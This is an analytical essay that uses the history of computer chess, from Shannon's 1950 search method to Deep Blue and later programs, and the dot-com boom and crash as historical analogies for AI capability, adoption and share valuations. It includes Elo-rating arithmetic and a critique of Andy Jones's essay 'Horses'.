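# Computer chess and the dot-com bust as historical analogies for AI progress

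## The two cases and the arguments built on them

People arguing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite computer chess and the internet boom of the late 1990s. Chess programs improved for decades before one of them beat the world champion in 1997. Internet shares rose steeply and then collapsed between 2000 and 2002, but the internet itself kept spreading. Writers draw opposite lessons from each episode. Some take chess as a warning that machines overtake people suddenly, while others stress that the winning machine could do nothing but play chess. Writers also use the internet boom to mock both people who doubted the technology and people who overpaid for internet shares.

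All of these are historical analogies, meaning arguments that because the present case resembles a past one in some ways, it will also resemble it in another. The past case (chess or the internet) is the source case, and the present one (AI) is the target case.

### Computer chess, 1950 to 1997

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how a general-purpose computer could play the game. His method combines a scoring rule with a search. The scoring rule assigns a number to any position, mostly by counting pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or a knight three. The search runs through the possible moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on to a fixed depth, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's small example,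 the machine has three possible moves, and the opponent's best replies leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so it chooses the move that leads to +1.

Searching all the way to the end of the game would give perfect play, but there are far too many continuations to check. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Practical play therefore depended on how far ahead a machine could look and how well it could score the positions it found, and engineers can improve both a little at a time.

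Shannon conceded that chess was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he wanted to use it as a way into harder problems, including translating between languages, routing telephone calls and logical deduction. The argument over what chess shows about intelligence also dates from the start of the research programme. Shannon noted that people generally think skilful chess requires thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

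Regular competition began twenty years later, in 1970, when the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, held the first tournament exclusively for computers, with six programs, at a New York hotel. Newborn, who helped organise it, recalls in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* (2020) that the audience laughed as one program made the worst possible eighth and ninth moves. Top players regarded the programs as a joke, and some grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) argued that good play needed intuition and that nobody could program it. A program by three Northwestern University students won all three of its games. The society repeated the tournament every year for a quarter of a century.

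Early researchers had hoped to make computers play as people do, by rules of thumb. According to the Computer History Museum's *Middle Game*, programmers in the 1970s kept some of those rules but relied on better search methods and faster, more specialised hardware to examine millions of positions, which no person could do. By the end of the decade many of the top programs played at the level that the US chess federation calls "Expert". Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, reached master strength in the early 1980s, and in 1989 two machines built at Carnegie Mellon University each beat a respected grandmaster, as the museum recounts in *Endgame*.

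Those games persuaded the computer company IBM to try for the world title. Its machine, Deep Blue, lost a match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes this as the first time a computer beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament controls, and credits brute computing force. People could still compete with computers after that. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, records that Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, winning two games and losing two. In 2020, Newborn wrote that there was no longer any contest between people and computers.

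### The internet boom, 1995 to 2002 and after

The internet grew out of networks that the US government funded. One of these was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up in 1985 to connect university researchers to five supercomputer sites. The NSF lifted its limits on commercial traffic in 1991. According to an NSF press release that MacLennan (1995) forwarded to a mailing list in *GONE*, the agency shut down the network's backbone, the trunk lines that carried traffic across the country, at midnight on April 30, 1995, and left that job to private companies. The internet had 16 million users and fewer than 5 million host computers that year, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*.

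By about 1998 the internet was a commercial medium. The University of Maryland's *Internet History* estimates that 50 million computers were connected in the late 1990s and puts the speed of backbone links at one gigabit per second, about twenty times NSFNET's 45 megabits per second in 1995. Money was also easy to raise. The investment bank Goldman Sachs points to the US central bank's interest-rate cuts in 1998, after a large hedge fund collapsed. The Nasdaq Composite, the US share index most associated with technology companies, rose 86% in 1999.

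The Nasdaq composite fell 78%, from a peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, to a low of 1,114.11 on October 9, 2002, according to an Associated Press report in BenefitsPRO (2013). It then had to more than quadruple to regain its peak. Over the same period, the Dow Jones industrial average lost 27% and the S&P 500 lost 44%. Many internet start-ups did not survive.

The Nasdaq did not close above its old record until April 2015. Fortune (2015) attributes the climb partly to biotechnology, social media and mobile phones, with Apple's shares in the lead, so it was not simply a return to 2000. By about then the internet had probably passed 3 billion users, according to the Internet Society's estimate, nearly 200 times as many as in 1995.

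### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives such arguments a simple form. The source case shares certain known features with the target case; the source case has some further feature; therefore the target case has that feature too, or one like it. Applied to AI and the internet boom, an argument of this kind might run:

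1. The AI boom resembles the internet boom, since in both of them investors put very large sums into a new technology and share prices stood very high against company earnings.
2. The internet boom ended in a collapse of share prices.
3. Therefore the AI boom will end in a collapse of share prices.

The resemblance in the first line is real. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by companies' average earnings over ten years, was close to its dot-com peak. But the two premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for deciding when such a conclusion does follow.

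Counting the resemblances between two cases is not enough to show that an analogy supports a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives a deliberately silly example. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among lines: everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups. The logical similarity is real, but nobody would conclude from it that lines of the same length gather in groups, because what makes swans flock has nothing to do with the logical properties of "same colour".

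So the inferred feature has to depend on the shared ones. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link between them in the source case. That is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin argued in 1749 that lightning agreed with laboratory electricity in twelve respects, so pointed metal rods would probably attract it too. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve shared features to this one. More recently, Paul Bartha has required a clear connection in the source case, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference in the target case that would break this connection.

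Under Bartha's test, the Shiller ratio belongs in the first premise of the example above because it is connected to the conclusion. A share price far above current earnings rests on an expectation that earnings will grow, and when investors lose that expectation, the price can fall a long way. Many leading companies in both booms also had their headquarters in California, but that similarity has no such connection and adds nothing to the argument. The test also shows what would defeat the argument. If the earnings of AI companies grew fast enough to justify their share prices, the resemblance in the ratio would remain but would no longer support the conclusion.

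A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Because cold hinders life, the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, even though its temperature was less like Antarctica's.

How good an analogy needs to be also depends on what someone uses it to show. Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough to justify looking into it. Someone who cites Deep Blue to show that AI might overtake human experts sooner than they expect needs about as much from the analogy as Darwin did. Someone who claims on the same evidence that AI probably will do so by a given year needs far more. People frequently move from the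 weaker claim to the stronger one, often within a paragraph.

### Capability, adoption and valuation

At least three quantities matter for the arguments about AI, and each has its own trajectory. Capability is what a system can do, as tests or contests measure it. Adoption is how many people and firms use a technology, and how much they use it. Valuation is what investors pay for the companies that make or use it.

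Chess history shows that adoption of a technology does not always track its capability. Prost describes how professional players took up computer databases of past games in the second half of the 1980s, when chess-playing programs were still too weak to help them. Before an exhibition in Hamburg in 1987, Kasparov found 192 of his opponents' games in about ten minutes, a search that could have taken his trainers days with books. Experts began to practice against the playing programs only around the start of the 2000s, after Deep Blue's victory.

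Internet adoption and valuation moved in opposite directions for years. In December 2013 the Nasdaq was still 20% below its March 2000 peak. Meanwhile, the number of connected computers grew from an estimated 50 million in the late 1990s to more than a billion by about 2015. Capability also increased, and by then a single mobile connection could carry more than the entire NSFNET backbone had carried in 1995. The computer counts are too rough to show how fast the internet spread in 2001, but they do show that use can grow enormously during a long slump in share prices.

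Valuations, capability and adoption affect one another. High valuations make it cheaper for companies to raise money for better equipment, so a crash can slow capability and adoption for a while. A forecast about one is still not a forecast about the others. "The internet crashed, and AI will too" is a reasonable argument about share prices, but the internet is a very poor precedent for the claim that people will stop using AI, because internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash.

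### The four arguments

Four arguments account for much of what people do with these two cases.

| Source case | Lesson drawn | Quantity | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Decades of steady improvement ended with machines suddenly passing the best people | Capability | AI will pass human experts in more and more fields, with little warning |
| Chess | A machine mastered a game that seemed to need intelligence and gained no general ability from it | Capability | Superhuman results on particular tasks will not add up to general intelligence |
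| Internet | Doubters dismissed a technology that then spread across the world | Adoption | AI use will keep spreading and today's doubters will look foolish |
| Internet | The technology was real and investors still lost most of their money | Valuation | AI shares and investment will fall steeply, even if the technology works |

Writers have also drawn other lessons from chess. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford uses it to reassure readers, because chess has had superhuman machines for decades. Prost makes a claim about adoption, treating the chess world as a small society that tends to feel the effects of information technology before everyone else does.

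The two internet arguments are compatible, though they look like opposites. Someone can expect AI to spread everywhere and also expect most of its current investors to lose money. Anyone who held both views about the internet in early 2000 would have been right.

The chess arguments are harder to reconcile because both concern capability. Deep Blue beat the champion, but according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, most commentators, including its chief designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, denied that it had shown true artificial intelligence. One could accept both lessons if AI systems acquired their skills as Deep Blue did, one at a time and each through separate engineering. Experts would then lose their lead in field after field, but no single system would be generally intelligent. A chatbot that writes code, analyses data and drafts reports does not fit that description very well.

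## The view that steady progress ends in sudden overtaking

In December 2025 Andy Jones published *Horses*, an essay that draws on three cases in which a machine improved gradually and then quickly overtook its rivals. Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote the essay as a five-minute talk, so it leaves a good deal out, and he says the opinions are his own.

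In the first history, Jones dates steam engines from 1700 and says they improved by about 20% a decade for the next 200 years, or nearly fortyfold in total. For the first 120 of those years, the number of horses did not fall at all. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years from 1985. Jones writes that in 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and that ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

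Jones's third example is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped coming. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at what Jones estimates is a thousandth of his own cost. He hopes people will get two decades, as horses did, but expects much less.

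Chess carries most of the weight here, because it is the only one of the three with a single scale that measures both competitors.

### From a straight line to an S-curve

Arpad Elo designed the rating system that bears his name, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. An average club player has about 1500 points, according to Prost, and a grandmaster more than 2500. The usual formula is

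E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and E is the expected score. Equal players expect 50% each, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Because a draw counts as half a point, E is a share of the points and not a chance of winning. A player who scores 90% may have won 80 games in a hundred and drawn the other 20.

The S-shape is easiest to see in the ratio between the two players' expected scores, which is 10<sup>d/400</sup>, where d is the rating gap. An extra 50 rating points multiplies this ratio by 1.33, whatever the gap. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year on an opponent whose rating stays fixed. When the program scores one point for every 24 the opponent scores, a year of progress raises its share from 4% to a little over 5%, which hardly anyone would notice. When the two are level, a year of progress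 raises its share from 50% to 57%. Once the program scores 24 points for every one the opponent scores, it has almost nothing left to gain and the curve flattens again.

Chess ratings from the 1980s fit this view well. In November 1985, the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess* reported that HiTech, the strongest machine to date, was rated about 2,250 and the best human nearly 2,800. A machine gaining 50 rating points a year would close that 550-point gap in 11 years, even though its expected score at the start, four points from a hundred games against the champion, would look hopeless.

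| Years after 1985 | Machine's rating minus champion's | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −550 | 4% |
| 3 | −400 | 9% |
| 6 | −250 | 19% |
| 9 | −100 | 36% |
| 11 | 0 | 50% |
| 13 | +100 | 64% |
| 16 | +250 | 81% |
| 19 | +400 | 91% |
| 22 | +550 | 96% |

The projection has computers overtaking the world champion in 1996. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov that year and beat him the next. The projection's accuracy is partly luck, since it assumes the champion's rating stays constant, and Kasparov's rose by about 90 points between 1988 and 1999.

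A web note on Jones's essay, *step changes from steady progress*, warns that people who watch only the flat part of the curve assume the machine will need as long again as it has already taken, when only the short crossing remains. This part of the argument is simple algebra, and it is correct. If a program's rating rises in a straight line and the formula holds, the program will at first lose almost every game against any fixed opponent and later win almost every game. How long the steep part lasts and whether chess ratings really did rise in a straight line still need to be checked.

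### Belle, HiTech and Deep Thought

Comparisons between the chess machines of the 1980s and human players depend on the rating scale, because the US Chess Federation and the international federation, FIDE, ran separate lists. In a December 1988 message in AIList Digest (1988), Feng-hsiung Hsu, then at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that US ratings were usually 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE ratings. Kasparov's FIDE rating was about 2760, which Hsu converted to a US rating of between 2830 and 2860.

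Hans Berliner, who directed the HiTech project at the same university, traced the progress of chess programs on the American rating scale in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988). He reported that the first program to play well enough for a national rating was MacHack VI, with about 1440 points in 1966–67. The Northwestern University program that dominated the 1970s began near 1600 and rose to about 1900 when it got a faster computer. The table shows what followed.

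| Machine | Rating | Scale | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle (Bell Laboratories) | 2203, its best in the early 1980s | US | First machine to earn the master title, 1983 |
| HiTech (Carnegie Mellon) | 2233 in October 1985; about 2405 in July 1988 | US | Beat grandmaster Arnold Denker 3½–½, September 1988 |
| Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon) | About 2660 over 25 games in 1988 | US | Beat grandmaster Bent Larsen, November 1988 |

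Deep Thought's figure is a performance rating, the rating that would match its results against those particular opponents. On a common scale, the machine trailed Kasparov by 170 to 200 points, which gives it an expected score of 24% to 27% against him. Comparing its performance rating directly with his 2760 would give a gap of only 100 points and an expected score of 36%.

Chess programs gained 965 rating points in the 22 years from MacHack VI to the 1988 version of HiTech. Berliner puts the rate at about 45 points a year, a figure other analysts had also reached. He also says that progress was not always continuous. By his numbers, HiTech's first record in 1985 was only 30 points above Belle's best. Cray Blitz, which ran on a very fast computer, took over as winner of the computer tournaments from 1983 but never achieved much against people.

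Human players also adapted to the machines. HiTech rose early on partly because opponents did not take it seriously and threw away winning positions. By 1988 about a third of players were using their right to refuse a game against a computer, and most of the rest came prepared. Some told the HiTech team that they had collected and studied all the HiTech games they could find.

The results against strong players were erratic, as one would expect from so few games near the bottom of an S-curve. When HiTech played Denker, a former US champion, their ratings were 2407 and 2410, so the rating formula predicted two points each from four games. HiTech won, though Berliner concedes in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* that Denker was less active than at his peak. Two months later, Deep Thought tied for first place with grandmaster Tony Miles in a tournament with a $130,000 prize fund.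 (Reports from the time date both machines' first wins over grandmasters to the autumn of 1988, not 1989.) Yet Berliner (1989) reports in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* that hardware and software bugs had spoiled Deep Thought's play at the US Open that August.

In October 1989, four strong human players met four machines, including Deep Thought and HiTech, in games of 25 minutes a side. The humans won 13½–2½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Harvard Cup 1989*. The machines' 16% score is what players rated about 290 points below their opponents would expect. Kasparov also beat Deep Thought decisively in a short match that year. But in December Deep Thought won all four of its games against David Levy, an international master who had challenged programmers to beat him for twenty years. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) reports that Deep Thought also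 won the 1989 computer world championship despite several programming errors. Someone who followed only one of these events could have formed almost any view of how close the machines were to overtaking humans.

### When grandmasters lost their lead

Jones's percentages do not fit his rate of progress. A score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points and a score of 10% to a deficit of 382, so a grandmaster's score falls from 90% to 10% when the computer gains about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes just over 15 years. In ten years at that rate, a grandmaster's score would fall from 81% to 19%, which is still a large reversal. Falling from 90% to 10% in a decade would require the computer to gain 76 points a year.

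His starting date is a bigger problem, because Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov by 2000. That summer a program called Deep Junior scored 4½ points out of 9 in a grandmaster tournament in Dortmund, Germany, where Kramnik also played. If those grandmasters could have taken 90% of the points from a computer, Deep Junior would have scored only about one point.

The ratings lead to the same conclusion. ChessBase's *Did Kramnik really play against the world's strongest program?* (October 2002) gives a rating of 2,763 on a Swedish list of chess programs for the latest Deep Fritz, which had just played Kramnik. A player would have needed a rating of about 3,145 on the same scale to expect to score 90% against it. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882.

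A better date for when a grandmaster would score 90% against a computer is about 1983. Belle's American rating of 2203 is equivalent to roughly 2103 to 2133 on the FIDE scale, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should score 89% to 91% against a machine of that strength. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, and the same grandmaster would score 9% against it. So the reversal Jones describes happened, but it took about 23 years and was largely over before his end date of 2010. This comparison mixes two rating scales and could be off by several years, but hardly by enough to make the ten-year figure correct.

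Computers overtook world chess champions slowly enough for people to follow the change match by match. Deep Blue lost the 1996 match 4–2 and, after heavy upgrades, won the rematch by only 3½–2½. Kramnik could still draw in 2002. In 2006 Kramnik, the reigning champion, lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer. That was ten years after Deep Blue's first win in a single game, and nobody has staged a major match of this kind since. But the matches were very short and involved different machines. In six games, turning one loss into a win moves the score by 17 percentage points, so the match results alone cannot show exactly when the best machine became stronger than the best person.

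### Thirty-four years of Swedish ratings

Jones's claim that progress is steady has had one fairly careful test, *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. The study used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another over thousands of games on standard hardware. It took the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumed a straight-line trend, and looked for jumps, measuring any jump by how many years of normal progress arrived at once.

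AI Impacts looked for jumps of ten years or more and found none. The only notable jump came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress. That year, the Swedish association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced an older version at the top of the list. In an earlier analysis that AI Impacts quotes, Katja Grace attributed roughly 120 points of the jump to the faster hardware and the rest to better software. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that moment, and the Swedish jump was larger by roughly the same amount than the jump on other lists that had not changed their hardware.

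That supports Jones. His rate is also about right, since the leading rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year. However, AI Impacts took the figures from Wikipedia without verifying them, and the list itself has limits.

A list limited to standard hardware leaves out Belle, HiTech and Deep Blue, which made history on special-purpose machines. Including them would probably have made progress look much less steady.

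The other limit is that programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs. Those games measure which program is stronger, but not how the whole list compares with human ratings. The Swedish association played several hundred games against people to set the level. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it still had to lower the list by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, because the top ratings were too high compared with human ones. The 100-point cut equals two years of progress at Jones's rate, so a trend line that runs through 2000 without adjusting for it is slightly too shallow.

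Lowering every rating by the same amount may not have been the right correction. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer-chess forum, argued that the SSDF list exaggerated the differences between programs. The programs shared the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better program beat a slightly worse one more often than their results against people would suggest. By human standards, the top programs were therefore rated too high and the bottom ones too low.

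ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* reported preliminary evidence that the strongest programs did worse than their ratings predicted against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than predicted against people rated above 2600. If both patterns were real, the programs' scores against humans changed less with rating difference than the Elo formula implies. Programs would then have taken longer to go from usually losing to usually winning, making the overtaking less sudden even if their ratings rose at a constant rate.

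How long the overtaking took also depends on which players the machines had to overtake. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. It counts from a 1957 program rated about 800 to Rybka, which was rated 2902 in 2006, when the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The early figure is weak because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 by about 1950. The end point is also debatable. The same group's study of the Swedish list treats machines as superhuman from Deep Blue's win in 1997, which would shorten the period to 40 years.

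The human range in chess is about 2,000 rating points wide, and machines took decades to cross it. They passed most casual players in the 1960s, reached master level around 1983 and beat the champion in 1997. Machines overtook any one player whose strength stayed the same fairly quickly, but they took so long to overtake chess players as a group that those at the top had plenty of notice. Jones's title for the horse and chess lesson, "Equivalence to humans was sudden", describes the individual's experience better than the group's.

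### What fifty points a year cost

Computer chess ratings rose in a straight line because the amount of computing behind them grew exponentially. Chess programs look ahead in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. If each position offers b moves worth examining, a search of n plies must examine about b<sup>n</sup> positions, so every extra ply multiplies the work by b.

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, measured how much searching deeper improved play by matching copies of Belle that differed only in how many plies they searched. Prost reports that each extra ply added about 200 rating points on average, although other accounts put the gain nearer 250 and say it shrank above a rating of about 2000. Computer scientists had not expected depth to matter so much. Marsland considered Belle's playoff win over the program Chaos for the 1980 computer world title perhaps the best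 evidence up to then that a deeper search more than made up for knowing less about chess.

A chess program's rating rises by a constant amount with each extra ply of search, and each ply multiplies the computing required by a constant factor, so the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power. When computers get faster by a fixed percentage each year, that logarithm grows by the same amount each year, so the rating rises in a straight line over time.

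In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated how chess programs' ratings rose with computing power, using programs from 1957 to 2019. (Neil Thompson, the lead author, is not the Thompson of Belle.) They used games against humans up to 2006 and games between programs after that. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, close to the 200 that the Deep Blue team had assumed when it planned its hardware. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year and their ratings by 37.6 points a year.

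These figures are consistent with each other. If an extra ply adds 200 points and a tenfold increase in computing adds 242, then searching one ply deeper takes a bit under seven times the computing. That multiple is far below the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position because programs skip most replies that cannot change the outcome. Gaining the 763 points between Jones's 90% and 10% would take about 1,400 times as much computing. If computing grows 38% a year, that takes 22 years, close to the 23 years between Belle in 1983 and Rybka in 2006.

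The same researchers found that differences in computing power explain 88% of the differences in chess performance, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better programming. This probably understates the role of software. Computers and programs improved over the same decades, so a regression can easily attribute to computing some of the gains that came from programmers. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have reached Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with massively more computing power. HiTech's developers raised its rating from 2301 to 2405 in 30 months by improving its chess knowledge and search, and Berliner says that speed had nothing to do with it.

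The steady progress in Jones's argument was never guaranteed, because it depended on computing power continuing to multiply and programmers continuing to find improvements. If either had stopped in 1990, when machines were a couple of hundred rating points below the best human players, the S-curve would have stopped with machines scoring about a quarter of the points against them. Chess would now be a standard example of a technology that came close to matching human experts but didn't.

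### Objections to the horse comparison

A commenter in *Horses*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, pointed out that two of the three series in Jones's essay, engine efficiency and chess ratings, describe performance, while the series for AI is capital expenditure. Jones estimates that the world spends the equivalent of 2% of US GDP a year on AI data centres and that this sum has been doubling. The chess research above links an input to a result, since doubling the computing added about 73 rating points, but there is no agreed way to convert spending on AI into performance. Jones could answer that the result he has in mind is the change in his own work, where 80% of the questions people used to ask him disappeared in six months. That is evidence, but it concerns one task at one company, and the company sells the product that took over the task.

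The examples also measure different outcomes, since chess results measure capability and the number of horses measures adoption. Horses disappeared when farms and households found it cheaper to own cars and tractors, not when an engine first outpulled them. Those vehicles mostly ran on petrol engines rather than the steam engines whose improvement Jones describes. This helps explain the gap in his dates between the end of the 120 quiet years in 1820 and the start of the collapse in 1930. His office example also mixes capability with adoption. Claude answered 30,000 questions a month where people had answered 4,000, so most of those were questions that nobody had been asking before. The old work did largely vanish, though, and the extra questions will not much comfort someone worried about their job.

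A more basic difficulty is that progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, illustrates this with two popular graphs of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, which rises gradually. The other graph plots time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete, and curves steeply upwards. According to the post, if the time horizon were a direct measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

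Chess has the same ambiguity, since progress in the same games can be linear or exponential depending on the measure. A gain of fifty Elo points a year is linear, but the ratio of expected scores it implies grows exponentially, by 33% a year.

There is a good reply to this objection for at least half of Jones's claim, that overtaking can be quick. The date when a machine matches a person, and the share of games it wins before and after, are the same whatever scale is used to graph progress. The forecast does depend on the scale. In 1985 someone could extend a straight line of Elo ratings to predict 1996 because the rating had a fixed meaning in terms of games and had risen fairly evenly for twenty years. A similar forecast for AI would need a measure with the same properties, and whether one exists is a separate question about AI's own record.

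The most emotional objection came from a Hacker News commenter who was appalled to see a graph of the horse population offered as a parallel to the human one, as if economics alone would settle the matter and the public had no say in which technologies it accepts. Jones does not predict that people will disappear, and his argument about speed does not depend on the horses. But the commenter has a point about what happens after machines overtake people. Owners decided whether to keep their horses based on cost. Chess players had lost to machines for good by 2006, but people kept organising human tournaments because they wanted to play in them and watch them. An Elo curve can't show whether office workers are in the position of the horse or of the chess player, because that depends on who decides whether to keep them and what those people are paying for.

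## The view that mastering chess showed little about general ability

Deep Blue's win gave sceptics an argument too. Step by step, it runs:

1. People took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.
2. Engineers mastered chess through deep search and special-purpose hardware.
3. Those methods did little outside chess.
4. So success on a test, even total success, need not signal general ability.

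In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that computers eventually mastered chess, but with techniques that had "little relevance to other tasks". He thinks people who treat a chatbot's exam results as a measure of its intelligence make a mistake similar to treating chess skill as a sign of general ability. He gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a famous probability puzzle, each with a word or two changed so that the usual advice was wrong, and it gave the usual advice every time. The models available to him are long out of date, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones, but a system can still pass a test in a way the test's designers did not anticipate.

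### Why people trusted the test

Chess had great prestige long before computers existed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how that prestige carried over into computing, where employers in the 1950s and 1960s looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Chess also had a notation, a huge stock of recorded games and a rating system, so researchers could show measurable progress every year while much of AI had little to show.

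In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell argued that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, and that it was valuable as an attempt to simulate human thought. Shannon had also preferred a program that considered only promising moves, as a person does, to one that considered every move. Tournaments counted only points, regardless of how a program chose its moves. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion by any method.

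People often accuse sceptics of changing their criteria once a machine has met them, and in 1997 some sceptics probably did. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake and remarked on how many people were now rushing to say that the victory had no bearing on AI's future. But Newell and Simon had set their condition in writing 39 years before the 1997 match, and a win alone could not meet it.

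AI researchers also overread chess results when it suited them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, as part of a wider attack on AI. Researchers arranged for him to play the program MacHack, which beat him, and they gleefully publicised the result. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his defeat had nothing to do with whether machines could think.

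### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue followed Shannon's scheme of searching ahead, scoring the positions and working backwards. For each move it went through roughly these steps:

1. Check whether the position appears in a stored library of openings or endgames. If it does, the library can supply the move.
2. Otherwise, generate the possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. Ensmenger puts the usual depth at six to eight moves.
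3. Score the positions at the end of this search, counting things like control of important squares as well as the pieces, and work back to the move with the best result.

A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning skips much of the search without changing the move chosen. In Shannon's example, three possible moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 after the opponent's best replies. If the machine has already calculated that the first move is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies, because the opponent can hold that move to −7 or worse.

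Deep Blue had 30 processors with 16 chess chips each and examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in a three-minute move.

"Brute force" is a slightly unfair name for this approach. Design slides from the computer chip conference Hot Chips describe a plan to put every scoring rule from chess books onto the chip, along with extra rules for the known weaknesses of computers. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, one of the builders says that the search had many selective elements, but also that the team solved the problem through engineering rather than by digging into the essence of human intelligence.

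Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess because most of its parts were specific to the game. Its move generator worked only for chess pieces, its scores were based on features such as pawns and bishops, and its library held chess positions. The only general part was a procedure for working backwards through a tree of options. That procedure needs fixed rules, a manageable number of options at each turn and a way to score an unfinished position. Tasks such as writing a letter or advising a patient have none of these.

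Deep Blue couldn't even discuss chess. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, points out that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, as any beginner knows.)

Spectators still saw a mind in Deep Blue. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge et al., 2019) describes a 1997 magazine article that dismissed the machine's first game as mere calculation but called its second brilliant and creative. An illogical sacrifice that looked like human ingenuity shook Kasparov himself. According to the magazine *Distillations*, the engineer Murray Campbell revealed much later that the move was a glitch.

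### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI. Geneticists had learned a great deal from Drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is cheap, breeds quickly and inherits traits in much the same way as other animals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that researchers had wasted the opportunity to learn from chess in the same way. In *AI as Sport*, a review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

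McCarthy named three things that human players do and that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that they got better results by examining everything.
- People reuse what they have learned. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. Later programs dropped this and spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times over.
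- People split a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. Programs treated the board as a whole.

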